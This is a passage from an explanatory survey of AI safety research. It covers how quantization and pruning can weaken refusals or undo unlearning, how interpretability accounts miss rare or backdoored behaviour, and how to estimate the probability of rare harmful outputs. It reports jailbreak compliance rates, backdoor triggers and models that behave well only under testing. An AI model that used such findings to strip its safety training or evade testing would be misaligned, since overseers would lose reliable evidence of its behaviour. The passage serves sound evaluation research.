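*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) tested this on BERT, an older language model, using yes-or-no questions about a text. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning made little difference to the final accuracy, but removing them after fine-tuning sharply reduced it. In some matrices of another model, Pythia, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle.

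One reason is that a singular value doesn't depend on the input. A direction with a singular value of 0.1 contributes 1 to the output if the activation along it is 10, while a direction with a singular value of 2 contributes only 0.2 if the activation is 0.1. Staats and colleagues found that, in several matrices, directions with very small singular values lined up with principal components of the activations, so these directions probably encode something learned from the data.

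They infer that compressing a safety-trained model could erase its safety training, but they didn't test refusals. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) supports this more directly by reporting that dropping small singular values weakens refusal, possibly because part of the activation that triggers a refusal lies along the dropped directions. The same compression made models more robust to adversarial attacks and less likely to leak training data, so it doesn't damage every kind of safety.

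### Rounding away an edit

Quantization coarse-grains the weights directly by giving every weight within an interval the same value. It can undo unlearning, which is training that tries to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private or copyrighted text.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning methods that also try to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21 percent of the knowledge that unlearning should have removed. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised this to 83 percent, but rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

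Zhang and colleagues explain that unlearning usually changes the weights very little, to protect average performance. In their illustration, weights range up to 200 in size, and the values they can be rounded to are 25 apart with 4 bits and about 1.6 apart with 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight by 3, its 8-bit value always changes. Its 4-bit value changes only if the move crosses a boundary between rounding intervals, which happens for about one weight in eight, so most weights keep the 4-bit value they had before unlearning.

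*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that, on a collection of news articles, rounding a model's weights to 4 bits raised the share of knowledge it retained despite unlearning from about 13 to 54 percent. The paper's explanation is that where the loss that enforces forgetting is sharply curved, even a small rounding error can raise that loss a lot.

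### When quality holds and refusals don't

Rounding can also affect refusals in models that nobody has edited. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and numerical format, covering six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, while a standard measure of text quality fell by less than 2 points or rose. The table shows four of these cases, with changes in percentage points. GPTQ and AWQ are common 4-bit quantization methods.

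| Model and method | Change in text quality | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to keep rounding errors low. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) points out that minimizing this kind of error does not show whether safety behavior is changing. But with Q4_K_M, a widely used 4-bit alternative, refusal rates as scored by an AI judge changed by less than 3 points.

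Other results are mixed. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier work and calls the evidence on quantization after training inconclusive. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) reports a general decline in trustworthiness after pruning, including a drop of nearly 10 percent in the robustness of Llama 3.1 8B.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) helps to explain the disagreement, because it found shifts in opposite directions among three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. After simple 4-bit rounding, Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8 percent of 400 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around refusals), down from 45.0 percent. Qwen2.5 3B became less safe in a different test, which supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. The model continued into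 harmful content in 24 percent of cases, up from 18 percent, and human labels suggested a larger increase. The third model showed no significant shift.

Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with other changes of the same size. Shuffled or random errors moved the results by up to several points in either direction, but their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the shift. When the real errors were halved, Llama complied 5.8 points less often than the original model. A purely linear effect would have produced a drop of about 5.2 points, and a purely quadratic one 2.6. So the first-order term, which the curvature formula omits, seems to matter most here. If so, a safety matrix alone would not predict whether a particular rounding error helps or harms.

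*Aligned but Fragile* (2026) warns that even generic noise in the weights may weaken safety. In Kaya's three models, the pattern of the error mattered more than its size.

Changes on individual prompts don't reliably indicate such shifts. Even 8-bit rounding, which didn't significantly change the overall rates, changed the verdict on 3 to 10 percent of Kaya's prompts that began with a compliant reply. Likewise, *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a quantization study in which 5 to 13.6 percent of answers flipped between right and wrong while accuracy fell by less than 2 percent.

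### Strong directions can be fragile too

Even so, a researcher with a suitable set of prompts can easily find strong signals related to safety inside a model. Both Kaya and Guo et al. cite a 2024 finding that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal. Wei et al. found that, for more than half of the attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens), the output of a single head was enough to tell harmful from harmless requests with over 95 percent accuracy. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a simple linear test can also detect harmful content partway through a reply, especially at the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn.

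Having so few strong directions may itself make refusal fragile, because there is no backup when a change disturbs one of them. This weakness is separate from low variance. In Kadadekar's experiments, the refusal direction hardly moved in any of the compressed models where it was measured (cosine similarity to the original above 0.97), even where refusals had collapsed. Kaya found that rounding pushed activations along the refusal direction whether or not the model's behavior changed. A coarse description could therefore keep the refusal direction and still miss a change in how later layers use it.

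Researchers can at least measure what matters for refusal, because they have lists of harmful requests. Guo and colleagues needed only 100 harmful requests to estimate a separate safety matrix.

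## Does a simplified account of a network hold on unusual inputs?

A researcher with a list of harmful requests can check whether a coarse description of a network still matches the network on those requests. For inputs that nobody has listed, an auditor has to trust that the two match, usually on the evidence of an average score.

### How researchers score an account

Many simplified accounts of a network describe a circuit, a small set of components and connections that supposedly performs one task. To test a circuit, researchers replace the signals from everything outside it with zeros, average values or signals recorded on another prompt, and check whether the network still gives the same answers. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* extends this idea to hypotheses in general. A hypothesis implies that certain activations could be replaced with those from other inputs without changing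 the network's behavior, so the researchers make those replacements and check whether the behavior stays the same.

A common score is the loss recovered, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) defines as

Φ = 1 − (L_account − L_full) / (L_zero − L_full)

L_full is the intact network's average loss, L_account is the loss when the account's prediction replaces part of the network, and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace that part. A score of 1 means the account's prediction doesn't increase the loss, and 0 means it does no better than zeros.

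Suppose a language model has an average loss of 3 per token, which rises to 8 when one layer is set to zero. A simplified account of that layer is exact except on one token in 10,000. On those tokens, replacing the layer with the account raises the loss from 1 to 11, as much as setting the layer to zero does. The average loss then rises by 0.001, so the account scores 1 − 0.001/5, or 99.98 percent, over all tokens, but zero on the rare ones alone.

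Averages can also hide errors that cancel. If the intact network prefers the right answer by a margin of 4 on each of two prompts, and a circuit gives margins of 6 and 2, the averages match even though the circuit is 50 percent off on each prompt. Scoring each prompt separately reveals these errors, but it can also make trivial differences look large. If the network's margin is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.05, the circuit is off by a factor of five, though the difference hardly matters. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) treats such extreme scores as artifacts, so a bad score on a single prompt doesn't always mean the circuit is bad.

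### Simplified models on shifted inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether simplified networks keep matching the originals when the inputs change. They trained small language models on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, a model must find the most recent one that is still open. It does this through attention. Each token has a query vector and a key vector, and at each token the model draws information mostly from the earlier tokens whose keys best match that token's query.

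The researchers simplified the second attention layer in three ways. The first projected the keys and queries onto their few strongest directions, calculated from 1,000 training strings, much as principal component analysis does. The second replaced each key and query with the center of the nearest cluster, and the third made each token read only from its best match.

Four directions were enough for the projected model to make the same prediction as the original on nearly 100 percent of new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always correct, but the projected model disagreed with it much more often. The original was correct on about 75 percent of strings nested more deeply than any in training. A version with eight directions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, including in cases where the original succeeded.

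The single-match version, by contrast, was faithful on every test except deep nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. An auditor who studied only this version would underestimate how often the original fails.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models consistently agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for names that had appeared earlier in the code, where simplifying one particular head reduced agreement to 75 percent on Java and to as little as 61 percent on the other languages. There was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

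One explanation is that the strongest directions depend on the sample used to find them. If so, adding unusual inputs to the sample should help. But Friedman and colleagues point out that a feature may account for little of the variance, even in a sample that includes it, and still matter for generalization. Their models were small, and simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger gaps than simplifying one component.

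### The worst inputs for three circuits

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined three published circuits in small language models and found that two can fail even on ordinary examples of the task they describe. The names circuit completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, the documentation circuit supplies the next parameter in the description of a Python function, and the years circuit completes a date range with a later year.

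For each circuit, they drew a million pairs of prompts. They ran the network on one prompt in each pair, but replaced the signals outside the circuit with those from the other prompt. They then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full network's. The table shows the results for closely matched prompts, as in the original studies of these circuits, and for any two prompts from the same task.

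| Circuit | Matched: mean | Matched: exceeded by 1 pair in 1,000 | Matched: worst | Any pair: mean | Any pair: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.59 | 3.85 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Documentation | 1.38 | 6.06 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Years | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

If the network is nearly certain of a name, the circuit gives that name a probability of about 55 percent at a divergence of 0.59 and about 0.015 percent at a divergence of 8.83. In one of the worst-matched cases, Stephen and Jacob are at a house and Jacob gives a necklace to somebody. The network predicts Stephen, but the circuit confidently predicts Jacob.

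The names circuit did especially badly when the gift was a kiss or a necklace. The researchers speculate that components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active in romantic ones. The dataset contained only eight objects, so other objects might reveal further failures. The years circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases with unmatched prompts, its top answer was the same as the network's.

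These are the worst cases in a random sample, and an attacker who searched deliberately might find worse ones. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated that 31,236 independent draws are enough to establish, with 99.9 percent confidence, an upper limit on the divergence for 99.9 percent of inputs, but the divergence on the remaining one input in 1,000 could be any size.

The choice of replacement signals made a large difference in these tests, and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can mislead researchers who compare circuits. Replacing the signals from outside a circuit puts it in conditions that never occur in the intact network, and some circuits score higher merely because they tolerate those conditions better. The researchers compared pairs of equally large circuits that four automated methods had found in pretrained language models. In 13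 to 24 percent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better average score was worse at reproducing the network's answers on new prompts. Restoring some of the intact network's signals corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases.

### Larger models and rarer tokens

Similar failures occur in larger models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested whether a circuit found on one variant of a task worked on another variant with different wording, complexity or subject. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant in only 40 of 126 pairs. One task asked which object was in a given box. In Qwen, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the prompt scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

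A circuit with a good average score may combine more than one mechanism. In Llama, a circuit for arithmetic scored −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on arithmetic. A circuit found on an equal mix of the two tasks scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, and most of its connections were also in at least one of the separate circuits.

The usual methods build a circuit by measuring how much each connection matters on each example and averaging the results, so a mechanism that very few examples use will almost certainly be left out of the circuit. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the examples by which connections matter for them, then finding a circuit for each group. This can separate mechanisms that nobody labeled in advance, but only if the dataset contains examples of each. The clustering proposed in *Fruit of Preterition* has the same limitation.

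A network can process some unusual inputs with the same mechanism it uses for common ones. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using a sequence-copying task. Some circuits came from prompts made of common tokens and others from prompts made of rare ones. The circuits looked different but generally worked on one another's prompts. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. So a simplified account may well hold on rare words if the network treats them like any others. A backdoor is a harder case because the network responds to the trigger with a different behavior.

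Makou and colleagues also found that a common shortcut can make a circuit look much better than it is. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only those the circuit specifies. This raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Turning an account into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the score with a theorem. They trained 151 tiny language models to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. For each model they proved a statement of the form

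average accuracy over all possible inputs ≥ b

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 percent, but a model with a realistic vocabulary and prompt length has too many possible inputs to test them all. Understanding how the model works can shorten the proof.

These models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copy what they attend to. Gross and colleagues used the models' structure to prove that a model is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones, which contain at most three different numbers, so the computer has to check only those. Still shorter proofs use more of the account and check fewer combinations.

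The table gives the amount of computation and the average result for several proofs, where v is the number of possible tokens, k is the length of the input and d is the width of the model.

| Proof | How the cost grows | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | vᵏ⁺¹kd | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | v³k² | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole account | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
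| Also approximate one part by its strongest directions, with a careful bound on the rest | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| The same approximation, with a crude bound on the rest | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

Doubling the vocabulary multiplies the computation by 32 for the first proof, by 8 for the second and by about 4 for the others. The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, yet loses less than 5 points of accuracy. The shorter proofs lose much more, and in the last two rows the result depends almost entirely on how well the researchers could bound what the approximation left out.

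*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism on both accuracy and simplicity. An explanation that omits something important can't give a tight bound, even if its average score is high.

The theorem still concerns average accuracy. A proved accuracy of 95.3 percent allows errors on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, and the proof can be completed without identifying them. The bound would have to exceed 99.99999 percent to rule out an error on any sequence. Gross and colleagues note that the method extends to other input distributions and performance measures, so a researcher could apply it to a specific danger, but the bound would have to be tight enough to exclude that danger.

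### Why unexplained errors spoil the bound

The proof has to assume the most harmful values for any part of the network that the account doesn't explain. It wouldn't be a proof otherwise, but the assumption is usually far too pessimistic.

In these models, the product of four matrices determines where attention goes. The product's strongest direction is about 620 times as strong as the next, so that direction alone approximates the product with little error. To save computation, Gross and colleagues also tried approximating matrices separately before multiplying them. They couldn't explain why the small errors don't reinforce one another, so they had to assume the worst case. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the accuracy bound worthless.

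The problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* derives a bound for a crosscoder, here a single dictionary that reconstructs the activations of many layers at once. If εₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, then

εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + tₗ

where Kₗ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs, and tₗ is the new error that the account introduces there. Suppose each layer can double a difference and adds a new error of 0.01. After 20 layers the bound is about 10,000. If the layers actually left the size of the errors unchanged, and the errors pointed in unrelated directions, the total would be about 0.04.

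*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* obtained meaningful bounds for individual feed-forward layers of a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, but not for the whole model. Part of the error arises when several features affect the same unit. A training penalty against this raised the strongest feature's average share of each unit's input from 30 to 80 percent and increased reconstruction error by only about 20 percent. Such a penalty can therefore make a dictionary easier to bound, though not yet by enough for the full model.

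### Residuals left on purpose

Coarse-graining omits some of a network's detail by design, so better interpretability research will not necessarily change that. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) raises the question of whether researchers who find no deception circuit in a simplified model of a network can conclude that the network itself is safe. They can do so only if they can also put a limit on what the omitted detail can do.

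Requiring the account to hold under every possible change to the residual would reject good accounts along with bad ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) illustrates this with a network that contains more circuits than neurons, most of them inactive on any given input. Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each add 0.01 to an output or subtract 0.01 from it, at random. Together they typically shift the output by about 1. An adversary who could switch off only the circuits that subtract would shift it by about 50, though perhaps no real input would ever do so.

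A more sensible requirement covers only the values that the omitted components can have for real inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove such guarantees for circuits in small image classifiers. Their software checks that a circuit's output stays within a fixed tolerance of the full network's output when the omitted components take any values they could have for images in a chosen region. This guarantee is close to the separation of scales that Greenspan and colleagues seek, and it defines exactly how far the discarded detail may vary.

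Circuits found with the usual zero or average replacements met this standard in only 33 to 63 percent of cases, depending on the dataset and the replacement. The certified circuits always met it and were about the same size. In a separate test, Hadad and colleagues kept the replacement fixed and varied the image. Circuits chosen by sampling stayed within tolerance throughout the region in 10 to 47 percent of cases.

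Certifying one circuit against changes in the omitted components took about 90 minutes for a classifier of small photographs, compared with a fraction of a second for the usual method. Current verification software can't handle the largest models. The guarantee also covered only small neighborhoods around sample images, so it would not cover a trigger that changes an image more than that.

As an alternative, Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates of how errors typically combine. These estimates would not explode in deep networks as the bounds do, because unrelated errors mostly cancel. But they would be wrong if the residual contained a backdoor, since an attacker can make many small, apparently unrelated contributions add up when the trigger appears.

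## Can the probability of a rare harmful output be estimated without observing it?

Even if nobody can prove that a model never produces a certain harmful output, it would help to know how often it does. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this problem low-probability estimation. Someone specifies a distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no test for the output, and the task is to estimate

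P = Pr(the model's output on a random input meets the test)

when P is too small to measure by running the model on random inputs.

Very small probabilities matter because people send these models so many queries. If 1.2 billion people each sent a model one query a week, and one query in a billion led to a particular harmful output, that output would occur about once a week.

Sampling can't reliably estimate the probability P of a harmful output when P is below about 1/n, where n is the number of samples. The expected number of harmful outputs is nP, so if P is 10⁻⁹, a million samples have only a 0.1 percent chance of containing one. Finding none wouldn't show whether P is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. If n samples contain no harmful outputs, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on P is about 3/n, so showing that P is below 10⁻⁹ would take about three billion samples without a harmful output. Estimating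 a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within 10 percent would take about 100 harmful outputs, or about 100 billion samples.

### Sampling from a different distribution

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the sample and then corrects for the change. The tester draws inputs from a new distribution that favors failures and weights each failure by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the input's original probability and q(x) is its probability under the new distribution. The total weight divided by the number of inputs drawn estimates the failure probability P. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, as long as the new distribution can produce every failing input.

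Suppose a word appears in one prompt in a million, and a model fails on one in 1,000 of the prompts that contain it and on no others. P is then 10⁻⁹. A tester who puts the word in half of all prompts will see about 50 failures in 100,000 runs. Each failing prompt is now 500,000 times as common as before, so it is weighted by 1/500,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁶. The 50 weights add up to 10⁻⁴, and dividing by the 100,000 runs gives an estimate of 10⁻⁹.

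The hard part is finding which inputs to favor. Wu and Hilton studied a very simple kind of failure, in which a model ranks one chosen token, the target, above all others. Their first method uses gradients to estimate how much each token at each position raises the target's score on average, then gives more probability to tokens that raise it. It treats positions separately, so it can miss a failure that depends on a combination, such as the last two tokens being identical. Their second method is a random walk through prompts that replaces one token at a time and tends to accept changes that raise the target's score. They adapted it from an algorithm for finding jailbreak prompts.

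Both methods return zero unless they find at least one failing input, so they are at least as hard as searching for an attack. But estimation can be much easier than search. The hash function SHA-256 turns any input into 256 seemingly random bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, but we can estimate that output's probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶ without searching, by treating the bits as fair coin flips.

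### Extrapolating from activations

Activation extrapolation fits a simple description to the model's activations or scores on ordinary samples, then calculates how often failures would occur if that description held, without searching for a failing input. The crudest version measures how far the target's score falls short of the highest score, assumes that this gap follows a bell curve, and calculates how often it would reach zero.

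Wu and Hilton's main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), uses the activation vector from which the model calculates its token scores:

1. The tester runs the model on n random inputs and records the vector for each.
2. Whitening rescales the vectors so that every direction has variance 1 and no two perpendicular directions are correlated.
3. The tester finds the shortest whitened vector for which the target ranks first, and takes its direction.
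4. Each recorded vector splits into a part a along this direction and a remainder b.
5. The tester combines every a with every b and counts the share of the n² combinations for which the target ranks first.

Suppose the target ranks first only if a is unusually large and b is also unusual, and each of these happens on one input in 30,000. A sample of 65,536 inputs will contain about two of each, but probably none with both. Pairing every sampled a with every sampled b gives 4.3 billion artificial vectors, of which about four are successes, so the estimated probability is roughly 10⁻⁹.

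This is correct only if a and b are independent. Whitening removes correlations, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If the unusual values of a and b always occurred together, the true probability would be one in 30,000, and if they never did, it would be zero. QLD is itself a coarse-graining because it keeps the separate distributions of a and b but discards how they vary together. It also recombines only parts that occurred in the sample, so it provides no information about an activation pattern that appears only with a trigger.

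### How Wu and Hilton compared the methods

Testing an estimator requires knowing the true probability, so the models had to be small enough to run billions of times. Wu and Hilton used language models with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal strings and strings of English words. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution to measure the true probabilities. They chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each method only about 65,536 runs of the model.

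They scored each estimate by

r − ln r − 1

where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An overestimate by a factor of ten costs 1.4, and an underestimate by the same factor costs 6.7. The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same best guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
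| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best. Its random-walk version had the advantage in larger models, probably because their outputs depend more on combinations of tokens. But even the lowest loss in the table is about the same as the loss from a tenfold overestimate. QLD improved only up to a point when given many more samples and remained worse than importance sampling, so the independence assumption was limiting its accuracy.

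Wu and Hilton still want better extrapolation methods because developers could use them to train a model to lower its estimated probability of failure, which could reduce failures that nobody has found. Doing the same with importance sampling amounts to finding failing inputs and training on them, which is ordinary adversarial training.

They also suggest looking for models that behave well only during testing, by using an input distribution that gives every possible input some probability. This would require estimating probabilities far smaller than any tested so far. If all five-token strings were equally likely, a particular five-token trigger would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁴.

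The tests were also limited because the tokens in each prompt were independent of one another, unlike those in real text, and because each failure was a single token that a developer could simply block. The failures people worry about usually involve long outputs or a series of actions.

### Scoring underestimates and splitting

The ranking also depends on how the researchers handled estimates of zero, for which their loss is infinite. They replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b and chose a, b and c to fit the known probabilities of other tokens. An auditor with a real model wouldn't have those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, removed the need for this correction with a different loss. For a true probability P and an estimate E, it is

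∫ (t − P)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = P to t = E

The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α determines how much more heavily the loss penalizes an underestimate than an overestimate. When ε is negligible, a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate receive the same penalty if α is 1.5. If α is 2, the loss equals Wu and Hilton's up to a scale factor, and the penalty for the underestimate is nearly five times as large.

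Parulekar and Liu also introduced an estimator based on splitting, which replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of activation vectors and scores each by how close the target is to ranking first. It discards the vectors that score below a cutoff, copies the rest, and changes the copies slightly at random, keeping only changes that leave the score above the cutoff. It then raises the cutoff and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares that pass each cutoff. If half the population passes each of 30 cutoffs, the estimate is 0.5³⁰, or about 10⁻⁹.

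Using the same models and input distributions as Wu and Hilton, they found that the ranking of methods depends on the penalty. With α at 1.5, splitting beat all other methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With α at 2, QLD beat splitting because it tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Importance sampling, which won the earlier comparison, often returned zero for those tokens.

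An auditor who mainly worries about underestimating the risk might therefore choose QLD, but its independence assumption only happened to produce overestimates on these tokens, and a different failure could make it underestimate.

Splitting also assumes that its random changes keep the vectors realistic, so the researchers fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to each coordinate of the whitened activations. Some estimates were far too low where the fitted tails didn't match the real ones, most visibly for hexadecimal strings. The method may also reach activations that no text can produce. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certification that a model is safe. The reference values are also uncertain at very low probabilities, since 4.3 billion samples contain only about four occurrences of an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹.

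### Rare responses to a fixed prompt

Chat models usually choose each token partly at random, so a prompt that normally gets a safe response may occasionally get a harmful one. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate how often this happens by training a copy of the model to produce the harmful response more often. They sample from the copy and weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. A penalty during training keeps the copy from concentrating on a few easy ways of producing the harmful response.

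The researchers tested the method on 319 events in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, which have about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the events were the appearance of a certain token in a response of up to 50 tokens. Such events have no safety meaning in themselves, but the researchers could calculate accurate reference probabilities for them, as low as 10⁻⁹. For 60 events in GPT-2 Small with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, they made repeated estimates, each from 128 responses. On average over these events, 95 percent of the estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true value. For events between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method needed on average over 800 times less computation than plain sampling, including the computation used to train the copy.

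The advantage was smaller for more complex events. When three tokens had to appear in a given order, the method was 35 times as efficient as plain sampling for an event with a probability of about one in 800,000. For an event that occurred once in 400 responses, plain sampling was about 59 times as efficient as the method.

The researchers didn't need examples of the rare response to train the copy, but they needed a signal that points toward it. For an agent that might delete important data, the signal could be the probability of a delete command. If the signal leads the copy to only some of the ways a failure can happen, the estimate can be badly wrong without warning. Suppose a model produces a harmful response in one way with probability 10⁻⁹ and in another with probability 10⁻⁷. A copy that learns only the first will usually give stable estimates about 100 times too low. Yang and colleagues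 acknowledge that stable weights can't show that the copy has covered every way the response can happen.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) split and merge partial responses without training a copy of the model. The model writes many responses in parallel, each with a weight. At regular intervals, the method groups similar responses, copies responses in groups with few members and removes some from crowded groups, while preserving each group's total weight. For example, if a single response is unusual, the method might replace it with ten copies that each have a tenth of its weight. The estimate is the total weight of the harmful responses at the end, and it is unbiased however the groups are formed.

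A poor choice of groups still makes the estimates erratic. In one test, a 33-million-parameter story model wrote a toxic continuation with a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. With 14,336 samples, plain sampling would find no toxic story in about 84 percent of runs. Grouping responses at random gave an estimate of zero in 91 percent of runs. The best version, which grouped responses by the model's internal activations early on and by their toxicity scores later, gave zero in only 3 percent. It was about twice as efficient as plain sampling, but the spread between runs was still larger than the average estimate.

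Liu and colleagues also tested a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, but its lowest failure rate in their main results was about one in 400, which plain sampling can measure easily. So the evidence for estimating very rare failures still comes mostly from small models and simple events.

This method can reuse the same samples for a broader definition of harm. For one story prompt, lowering the toxicity threshold raised the true probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Reusing their existing samples, the versions that used internal activations came within about 2 percent of the new probability. Two methods that had steered their samples toward the original definition underestimated it by about 60 percent.

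Another method, by Jones and colleagues, forecasts how risk grows with the number of queries. Parulekar and Liu explain that it fits extreme value theory, the mathematics behind the weakest-link calculations for materials, to results from smaller tests. It therefore requires the same caution as extrapolating a material's strength to its rarest failures.

### Predicting tails without any samples

In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center described a way to estimate rare probabilities from a network's weights alone. Their paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, covers multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of layered network, mostly ones in which each unit applies a fixed function called ReLU. The weights are random, but the method estimates the behavior of one particular network rather than an average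 over many.

The method, cumulant propagation, follows the distribution of activations through the network. It describes this distribution by its cumulants up to some order K: the means, the covariances and, if K is 3, the third-order cumulants, which measure lopsidedness. The calculation has four steps:

1. The inputs follow independent bell curves, so all their cumulants are known. Each variance is 1, and every other cumulant is zero.
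2. A weight matrix W changes the vector of means μ into Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ into WΣWᵀ. Similar formulas apply to the higher cumulants.
3. For ReLU, the method uses a series of polynomials suited to bell curves to calculate the new cumulants, and drops most of those above order K. A neuron whose input has mean 0 and variance 1, for example, has a mean output of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34.
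4. The second and third steps repeat until the calculation reaches the output.

Dropping the higher cumulants works because each neuron in a wide random network adds up many weakly related inputs, so the sum's distribution is close to a bell curve. This resembles the renormalization of sums, in which the higher cumulants shrink in every round, except that ReLU creates new ones at each layer. The mean squared error falls as 1/nᴷ in a network of width n, so with K = 3, doubling the width divides the error by eight.

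A cumulant's order doesn't alone determine whether the method can drop it. The covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so its higher powers soon become negligible. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so the method must calculate terms with repeated neurons separately. When K is odd, it also keeps one number that summarizes part of the next order. When the researchers removed these two corrections, the error stopped falling with width. They found the corrections by analyzing the error mathematically, much as physicists identify which irrelevant variables they can't set to zero.

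To test the method on rare events, the researchers took 205 random networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU in each with a rule that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of exceeding 3. With K set to 3, the method took about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. Sampling that many times can't reliably measure probabilities below about one in 5,700. For probabilities 100 times lower, about one in 570,000, the method's relative error was still under 30 percent. It beat the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times below the sampling limit.

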